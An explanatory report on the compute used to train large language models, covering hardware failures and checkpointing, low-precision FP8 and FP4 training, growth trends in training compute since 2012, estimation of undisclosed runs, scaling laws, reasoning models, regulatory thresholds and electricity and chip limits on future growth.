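Most large training runs are synchronous: every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so a slow GPU can delay thousands of others and a broken one can stop the whole run. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, most often in the GPUs or their memory. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

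Each GPU in that cluster was fairly reliable. Assuming all 16,384 ran throughout, there was one unexpected interruption for every 5.8 years of GPU time. Interruptions become frequent because a run uses so many chips, and at the same rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour.

To limit the damage, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and of the training program's position in the data. After a failure, the run restarts from the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. The usual compromise is the Young/Daly formula:

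time between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If a save takes five seconds and failures come every four hours, the best interval between saves is about six minutes. The Apertus team used this formula and chose to save every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. That seems rather long given that they describe saves of a few seconds and failures every few hours, unless saving had overhead they didn't include.

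Beam shows how much time restarts can take. Its training recovered from 103 interruptions. The median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, including 5.5 minutes spent detecting the failure, clearing the old job and finding working machines. The run then took a median of another 50 minutes to get back to 95 per cent of its usual speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before recovering fully.

At the median restart time, 103 restarts would have taken about 17 hours, or 3 per cent of the run, but the developers lost 23 per cent. They used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, which explains about a third of the loss. Repeated work and a few long outages probably account for most of the rest. For the last fifth of the training steps, they restarted the run with fixes that included better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule. The productive share rose to 92 per cent,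 so much of the earlier loss was avoidable.

### Training in FP8 and FP4

A developer can also speed up arithmetic on the same chips by using numbers with fewer bits, provided that the model still learns well. Developers usually check this by looking at the loss, a measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a final loss 1 or 2 per cent higher may cancel much of the gain from faster arithmetic.

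FP8 training doesn't work for every model, although Nvidia's researchers describe it as widely adopted. The Apertus team switched their smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Training became 26 per cent faster, and the loss rose by only about 0.01 at first. After another 300 billion tokens the loss rose much more, and the team went back to the earlier format. They later made FP8 training more stable by changing the model's design. Beam's developers trained mainly in BF16, although their chips can do FP8 arithmetic twice as fast.

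FP4 is harder because its only values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives each block of 16 numbers a shared scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.012, the scale is 0.002 and the computer stores that number as 6. It stores 0.0045, which is 2.25 times the scale, as 2, and rounds 0.0003 to zero. Always rounding 2.25 down would push the training steadily in one direction. The software therefore randomly rounds the figures that guide the adjustments up or down, so that 2.25 becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 otherwise, which averages 2.25.

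In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once in FP8 and once mostly in FP4. The FP4 model's loss stayed within 1 per cent of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher. The two scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58 per cent for FP4 and 62.62 for FP8), but the FP4 model did worse on programming, averaging 56.7 against 59.5. Nvidia suspects that noise in the programming tests caused this gap.

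Training failed when Nvidia used FP4 in every layer it had planned to convert, so it kept 16 per cent of those layers in BF16. A GB200 does FP4 arithmetic four times as fast as BF16. If 16 per cent of the work stays in BF16, the whole computation runs at most 1 ÷ (0.16 + 0.84 ÷ 4) = 2.7 times as fast as it would entirely in BF16. Using FP8 throughout would make it twice as fast.

Nvidia has since used this approach on larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and a training corpus of 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. FP4 training is therefore possible at large scale, although both examples come from the company that sells the chips.

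Results also depend heavily on the method. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared ten ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model in FP4 on 160 billion tokens. The final loss was 0.87 to 6.5 per cent higher than in BF16, and the best method kept the last four blocks of layers in BF16. Each figure is a single reading at the end of a fairly short run, so small differences between methods mean little. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a comparison of methods on medium-sized models, cautions that its conclusions may not hold for larger runs.

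### How long a very large run would take

The table shows how long different machines would need to perform 5×10^26 FLOP, about 13 times the training compute of Llama 3 405B. Each row assumes that the run fits the machine perfectly and continues at the listed speed without interruption.

| Machine | Speed, exaflop/s | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner, at its HPL speed | 0.001026 | 15,400 years |
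| The 4,096 chips that trained Apertus | 1.33 | 12 years |
| LineShine, at its HPL speed | 2.198 | 7.2 years |
| The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3 | 6.55 | 2.4 years |
| LineShine, at its HPL-MxP speed | 7.92 | 2.0 years |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents at 35% utilisation | 519 | 11 days |

LineShine's estimated training times are optimistic because they are based on its HPL-MxP speed, which is 72 per cent of its 16-bit peak. None of the large training runs described above came close to that share. At 35 per cent of its peak, LineShine would need about four years.

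The last row uses Epoch AI's November estimate for Colossus 2 and is optimistic in other ways. The 35 per cent comes from Llama 3, which was trained on far fewer chips. At Beam's overall 13 per cent, the run would take 30 days. Since each chip at the site matches about 2.5 H100s, the site would have about 600,000 chips. At Llama 3's failure rate, a failed chip would interrupt the run every five minutes. A restart like Beam's takes longer than that, so training would have to continue while the software replaced failed chips.

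The amount of text per step is another obstacle. Llama 3's training run processed about 16.8 million tokens in each step, or 1,024 per GPU. Spread over 600,000 chips, the same step would give each chip about 28 tokens. The developer would have to use much larger steps or only part of the site.

### How developers divide their computing power

A developer rarely gives all its chips to one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. That year the company split its computing power about evenly between R&D and inference. In 2024 a larger share went to R&D, and most of that was used for experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI has found the same pattern at other developers.

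Experiments take so much compute because a developer has to test many designs, data mixtures and settings on smaller models before committing to an expensive run. To choose the size of Llama 3 405B, Meta first trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters.

By a rough calculation, a single training run can use a small share of a company's annual compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million during 2025, which implies an average of about 900,000 if it grew at a constant percentage rate. At 35 per cent utilisation, that average would supply nearly 10^28 FLOP in a year, so a run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take about 5 per cent of the total.

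Epoch AI bases these estimates largely on OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and on assumptions about which chips the company used. The estimates probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), including these chips could add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total, all of it for inference.

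The line between training and inference is also becoming less clear. After the main training run, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Beam's developers did this for about four weeks on some 10,500 GPUs, using more than twice the GPU time of the main run. For every GPU that adjusted the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others ran it to produce attempts, so about four-fifths of the chips in this stage of training were doing inference, which the formula of six operations per parameter per token doesn't count.

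## How training compute has grown and what it buys

Developers have increased the compute used to train the largest language models about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is roughly a billion times the compute used for AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. But at least one leading model, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than its predecessor. More compute has reliably lowered the prediction error of language models, though by less with each tenfold increase.

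### The first measurements

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the training compute behind about 15 prominent AI results from 2012 onwards. It used two methods, one based on counting operations and the other on hardware use, and compared the estimates where possible. Training AlexNet took 90 passes through 1.2 million images, with 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Counting two operations per step, and multiplying by three to cover the forward and backward calculations, gives just under 5×10^17 FLOP. For the second method, AlexNet trained for five and a half days on two gaming GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 teraflop/s. At an assumed utilisation of 33 per cent, that also gives about 5×10^17 FLOP.

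OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing itself, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues used a much larger sample of 123 systems going back to 1952. They mostly chose papers with more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or a clear advance on earlier results, and counted only the compute used in the final training run. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute. To allow for errors, they repeated each fit 1,000 times on random resamples of the data, multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two.

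| Study | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 15 prominent results | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19, all sizes | 1952–2009 | 21 months | 1.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98, all sizes | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 unusually large ones | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
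| Epoch AI | top five language models at each date | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

The two early studies disagree less than they appear to in the table. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. The growth rate changed after 2017, just as OpenAI published its post.

### Why the early rate did not last

In 2012 a researcher could set a record with two gaming GPUs, so training compute could still grow a lot by buying more of them. According to OpenAI, most results before 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and large ones in the next two years used 10 to 100. Better methods of dividing the work among chips then allowed much larger runs.

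Carey (2018) soon pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that runs growing this fast would become unaffordable. One rough estimate puts the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million. If compute grew 11.5-fold a year and each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing every year, the cost of a run would rise eightfold a year. By the end of 2022, a single run would have cost over $1 trillion, the figure OpenAI gave for the world's annual spending on computer hardware. CSET's *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from a policy research centre in Washington, likewise found that the trend would become unsustainable before the end of the decade, even if compute per dollar doubled every two years.

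Growth slowed sharply well before it reached any such limit. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's rate implied about ten doublings. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020 by his estimate, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Sevilla and colleagues explain the slowdown by splitting the data into two trends. They think training compute for most models kept doubling about every six months, while a separate group of very large corporate projects started in 2015 with far more compute and grew more slowly. Their suggested reasons for the slower growth are the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building software for such large runs, limited budgets, and companies keeping their biggest models to themselves. But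 they picked the members of the large group by eye before finding a statistical threshold that matched, and they say they aren't confident in the distinction.

A simpler explanation is that the AlphaGo programs were far ahead of their time. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used more compute to train them than anyone would use for a language model for years. As a result, growth looks steep in data that ends in 2018 and flat in data that starts there. Leaving out the two largest AlphaGo programs shortens the doubling time of the training compute record to 7.5 months for 2016 to 2022, and growth since then has been faster still.

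### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI bases its fivefold annual growth rate on language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. At that rate, compute grows about 10,000-fold in nearly six years. An earlier Epoch AI study, with data up to May 2024, found that compute grew four- to fivefold a year among notable models as a whole, the largest models, language models and the best models of leading companies.

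The record for training compute grew at a similar rate if measured from GPT-3. Based on Lyzhov's ratio and OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, it rose about 2,200-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.5-fold a year. The rate drops to less than threefold a year if measured from AlphaGo Zero, but that is an exceptional starting point, as Summit is in the record for AI supercomputers.

Grok 4's total is an estimate. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled up, and estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At 0.99 petaflop/s, that many H100-hours could supply at most 8.8×10^26 FLOP in BF16. A total of 5×10^26 would therefore require 57 per cent utilisation, well above Llama 3's average of roughly 35 per cent. If xAI did much of the work in FP8, the required utilisation could be as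 low as 29 per cent. Otherwise the true total is probably nearer 3×10^26.

Epoch AI's summary page still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, more than a year after its release. The forum comment *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that the big models of late 2025, probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, used 10 to 25 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which would put these models at about 2×10^26 to 5×10^26 FLOP, no more than Grok 4.

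If the trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run of November 2026 would have used about 4×10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 could supply that in about three months at 35 per cent utilisation, so hardware alone doesn't rule it out. It is unclear whether growth has slowed or developers have become more secretive.

### Estimating undisclosed runs

When a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, anyone can estimate training compute by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six. If it publishes the hardware and the length of the run instead, analysts multiply the hardware's peak speed by the running time and by utilisation, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50 per cent for typical large runs. Sometimes analysts have only a remark about cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI infers from this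 that the training used between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP.

For models with no such details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute in models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve matches the undisclosed model's score. It takes the median of the estimates from several tests. To check the method, Epoch hid the true compute of known models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3 405B the method gave 2.6×10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8×10^25, but for DeepSeek-V2 it gave 4.6 times the true figure.

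Estimating training compute from a model's scores gives too high a figure for developers that use compute more efficiently. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models because their scores also depend on how long they run for each answer. These estimates aren't evidence that compute improves scores, because they are based on that assumption.

Estimates of the training compute for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, differ by about a factor of 3. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4×10^25 FLOP, while the essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* says the model used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, which would be about 2×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI considers its "confident" figures accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. Errors of this size often make a ranking of two individual models unreliable, but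 a growth rate fitted over several years can still be sound if the errors don't all drift in the same direction.

### Why training outgrew the machines

The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year. Across 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 1.5). Together these account for 3.5-fold annual growth in training compute, so fivefold growth would require another factor of about 1.4.

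Some of the remainder comes from companies using more than one site. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for that model. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters. Developers may also be using larger shares of their machines. Apertus ran on less than half of Alps, but a company under pressure to release a better model has good reason to use everything it can.

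The two growth rates also come from different datasets. The 2.5-fold figure includes government machines, which train few of the largest models. The leading company-owned machines grew 2.7-fold, and using that rate reduces the unexplained factor to 1.3. A move from BF16 to FP8 would also widen the gap, because a chip completes more operations in FP8 while its 16-bit rating stays the same.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* offers a more direct check. It divides the training compute of each of 19 large models by the length of the model's training run, which gives the hardware's average speed. That speed grew 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.3 to 4.3. The interval includes 2.5, so the unexplained factor may be partly noise.

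Higher spending accounts for most of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that each year the cost of training rises 3.5-fold, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a third to a half. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies the use of more chips as the most important driver since 2018, ahead of longer training runs and better hardware.

### The nine-month limit

Developers can't keep making training runs longer, because chips and training methods keep improving and a run is largely limited to those available when it starts. Waiting to start lets a developer use better ones.

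Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run that starts earlier has more time but begins with worse technology. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, then

value of a run = length × g^(−length)

with the length in years. The first factor rises as the run gets longer and the second falls. Their product is greatest when the length is 1 ÷ ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm.

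Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and hardware per dollar 1.35-fold, so g is about 4.05. Its natural logarithm is 1.4, so the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A run twice as long that ended on the same date would be worth 26 per cent less, and one half as long would be worth 18 per cent less, so a company whose customers want a model sooner loses little by stopping early.

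The best length for a training run depends mainly on how fast training methods improve. If they improved twofold each year, the best length would be about 12 months, and if they improved sixfold, it would be less than six. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Growing budgets would also be a reason to delay a run, but Epoch AI leaves them out of its main estimate because a developer can add new chips during a run.

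If current trends continue, the longest training runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless developers bought chips faster or connected more sites.

### What ten times more compute buys

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the standard study of what extra compute buys. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

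loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over a large amount of text. No model could get the loss below 1.69, because the next word can't always be predicted from the text before it. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

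Compute is 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute has to decide how to divide the increase between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion, which means multiplying each by about 3.16, the square root of ten. The table starts from their model, Chinchilla.

| Training compute, FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
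|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9×10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| 5.9×10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 |
| 5.9×10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072, or 3.7 per cent, and the second by 0.051. At fivefold growth a year, each tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The first raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent. Because probabilities multiply across tokens, a passage of 100 tokens becomes about 1,300 times as likely under the larger model.

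The exact numbers are less certain than the shape of the curve. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data they recovered from the original paper's charts, and with their constants the first step lowers the loss by about 0.053. The constants also depend on the text and how the software splits it into tokens.

The formula helps to judge training in short number formats. Nvidia's FP4 model ended with a loss about 1.5 per cent higher than its FP8 model. Near Chinchilla's level of loss, making up that difference would take two to three times as much compute, which is more than FP4 saves over FP8. The comparison is rough because Nvidia trained on different text.

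### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with the abilities that people care about. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a hard piece of reasoning right, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token in those cases from 10 to 90 per cent. The average loss would fall by 0.002, about a thirtieth of the 0.072 drop from the first tenfold step. Better predictions of punctuation and place names could produce that whole 0.072 drop without any improvement in reasoning.

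Many tasks also require a series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps correctly in 12 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, the success rate is 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 82 per cent. A steady improvement in accuracy per step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. The same improvement barely changes the score on a test where models are already close to the maximum.

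Compute and test scores are still clearly related when training methods stay the same. In 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses them to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, and finds that GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. The comparison depends on the tenfold figure for GPT-4.5's compute. If Epoch AI's lower estimate is right, the model did better than the trend.

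The relationship is much looser between companies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people in the field suspect that xAI's methods were less advanced than its competitors'.

### GPT-5 and its smaller training run

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-4 used 2×10^25 FLOP, so at that rate GPT-5 would have used about 2×10^27. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which on most estimates means less than a tenth of 2×10^27 FLOP.

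Post-training, the stage after a model has learned from ordinary text (pretraining), explains this. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques then produced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.

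OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training a larger model takes more experiments and good training tasks, and competitors such as Anthropic were already ahead in programming. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, claims that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

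The case makes training compute a weaker measure of how good a model is, though it doesn't contradict the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which describes pretraining with fixed methods. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year, compared with fivefold among the models that used the most compute.

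A smaller final run doesn't mean GPT-5 was cheap to develop. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and most of it went to experiments.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training would soon make up too much of the total to keep growing as quickly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction is hard to check without a published compute figure.

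### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning, the main technique behind reasoning models, initially used so little compute that the amount could grow quickly. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, released five months earlier. Epoch AI cites one estimate of a tenfold increase every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 100 per cent in eight months. After that, another tenfold increase would need a machine several times larger.

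Reinforcement learning also gets less information from each operation. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while in reinforcement learning a model may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single score for whether the answer was right. Suitable tasks are scarce as well. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but SemiAnalysis notes that developers have to build most reinforcement-learning tasks from scratch.

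Reasoning models use more compute per question because they generate reasoning before they answer. Producing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, so a model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 5×10^13 FLOP for a 500-token answer. Writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning first adds about 2×10^15 FLOP, roughly 40 times as much as the answer itself.

Longer reasoning moves some computing from training to use. Suppose it let a developer train a model with 2×10^25 FLOP instead of 2×10^26. The extra computing for each answer would use up the saving after about 90 billion answers, or three months for a service that gave a billion such answers a day. Long reasoning makes most sense for difficult questions, where a better answer is worth more than the extra computing.

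Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single figure. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Reasoning has clearly helped, but the comparison combines the effects of better training and more computing per answer, so it can't show the current effect of training compute alone.

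### How fast training methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency triples each year, with a 90 per cent interval of two- to sixfold. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, a threefold gain would have the same effect as increasing compute 15-fold a year with unchanged methods. Across the interval, the equivalent growth ranges from 10-fold to 30-fold a year, so after three years the high estimate would be 27 times the low one.

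Estimates disagree by more than the interval suggests. Epoch AI puts the saving from reasoning techniques at roughly tenfold, which would equal about two years of normal progress in one step if it applied to all tasks. It also finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. But prices also reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and competition, so they are a poor measure of training efficiency.

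Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the gains, which an earlier estimate put at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and other published innovations contributed a further factor of less than ten. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with compute.

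The rate of algorithmic progress may depend on how much compute a developer uses. If so, someone training a small model has gained much less from better methods since 2012 than a company with a huge cluster, and part of what looks like progress in methods comes from scale. A developer that stopped adding compute would also see its methods improve more slowly than threefold a year.

### Legal thresholds

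Some laws use training compute to determine which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models above 10^26. At fivefold annual growth, the compute used in the largest training run rises from the lower threshold to the higher one in about 17 months. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that might exceed it. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 (61 to 528 across its slower and faster scenarios). Regulators will have to supervise many more models or keep raising the limits. A fixed limit also becomes less accurate as methods improve, because developers can stay below it while training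 models that would once have needed several times as much compute.

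## What could slow the growth

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's estimated 5×10^26 FLOP, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 3.5×10^30 FLOP, 7,000 times as much as Grok 4. Its developer would need enough electricity, chips and money, and a way to use all the chips to train one model. Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to become the main constraint, because no known industrial site uses as much as the largest AI machines would need by then.

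### Electricity at a single site

According to Epoch AI, the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. This capacity is IT power, the power available to the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment add another 20 to 50 per cent.

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's New Carlisle site first at 1,037 megawatts, with Colossus 2 at 946. By 23 November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which put it in the lead. This order could still be wrong, because the two estimates differ by a factor of only 1.2, and about 80 per cent of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle has 83 per cent of Colossus 2's power but only 55 per cent of its computing capacity, because Amazon's own chips do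 less arithmetic per watt.

The power a site needs grows more slowly than its computing capacity because newer chips are more efficient:

growth in power = growth in computing capacity ÷ growth in efficiency

The largest site's computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues found that the amount of 16-bit arithmetic leading AI supercomputers delivered per watt grew 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Nearly all of that gain came from new chips, since cooling and power conversion already wasted little. Dividing 3.3 by 1.34 gives 2.46-fold annual growth in power. The table applies these rates to Colossus 2.

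| November | H100-equivalents | IT power, gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.2 |
| 2027 | 4.9 million | 3.1 |
| 2028 | 16 million | 7.6 |
| 2029 | 53 million | 19 |
| 2030 | 175 million | 46 |

New York City's peak demand is about 11 gigawatts, so a single site would pass it during 2029. Efficiency seems to have improved a little faster recently. The power record doubles every ten months and the capacity record every seven, which implies that efficiency improves about 1.43-fold a year. That rate would lower the 2030 figure to 35 gigawatts, which is still far more than anyone is building.

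The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which is due to have 2.26 gigawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. At the recent rate of growth, the largest site would have over 4 gigawatts by then. The ranking includes planned sites only once construction has started, so a company that builds quickly could still add a larger one.

Growth in computing capacity may slow less than growth in power. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents on about 1.6 gigawatts, nearly twice as many per watt as Colossus 2. Some of that gain per watt may depend on the number format, because a Rubin chip matches nearly nine H100s in the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI uses for its ratings but four in 16-bit formats.

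### The 9-gigawatt extrapolation

Pilz and colleagues made a more modest projection in early 2025. They started from Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, 300 megawatts of power and $7 billion of hardware. They assumed that the annual growth rates since 2019 would continue, at 2.5-fold for performance, 1.6-fold for the number of chips, 1.9-fold for hardware cost and about twofold for power.

| June | 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | Chips | Power, gigawatts | Hardware cost |
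|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5×10^20 | 300,000 | 0.6 | $14 billion |
| 2028 | 3×10^21 | 800,000 | 2 | $50 billion |
| 2030 | 2×10^22 | 2 million | 9 | $200 billion |

The power figures include cooling. The cost figures exclude the buildings and their electrical equipment. At $10 billion per gigawatt, these would add roughly $90 billion to the cost of the 2030 machine.

Pilz and colleagues thought the chips and the money were attainable. Two million chips would be between 1 and 27 per cent of the world's output in 2030, depending on how fast production grows. They expected trouble with permits, equipment and local opposition in supplying nine gigawatts of power, the output of about nine nuclear reactors.

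The largest site, Colossus 2, has so far grown faster than the researchers projected. It is about six months ahead of the projection in computing capacity. It probably needs around 1.7 gigawatts, including cooling, which puts it about a year ahead in power. Companies have found electricity more easily than the researchers feared, at least up to the first gigawatt or two.

### Chips, memory and building time

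The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, when demand surged after ChatGPT and Nvidia was selling its new H100, the rate was about sixfold. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year. Together, these increases give growth of about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). If spending stopped rising, the computing power sold each quarter would grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

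Buyers can't always get more chips right away, even when they have the money. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* identified two production bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. A manufacturer that runs short of memory can't finish more accelerators, even if it has enough processor dies.

The 2026 memory shortage has also affected buyers outside the AI industry, as TOP500's organisers complained in November. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30 per cent that year. The increase shows that computing capacity is scarce, but not how much of the scarcity comes from memory.

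Data centres also take time to build. A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years, but the pace varies a lot. Colossus 2 went from no computing capacity in February 2025 to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026. Hyperion's projected capacity arrives in January 2028, about three years after Epoch AI's record of the site begins in December 2024. Once the roof is on, Epoch AI allows 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network.

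These delays matter because companies prefer to see whether one investment pays off before they make a larger one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that a developer has good reason to expand in tenfold steps and decide after each whether to continue, instead of risking everything on a thousandfold expansion. Each step was quick when developers could rent the chips, but a step can now require a new data centre or even a new chip factory.

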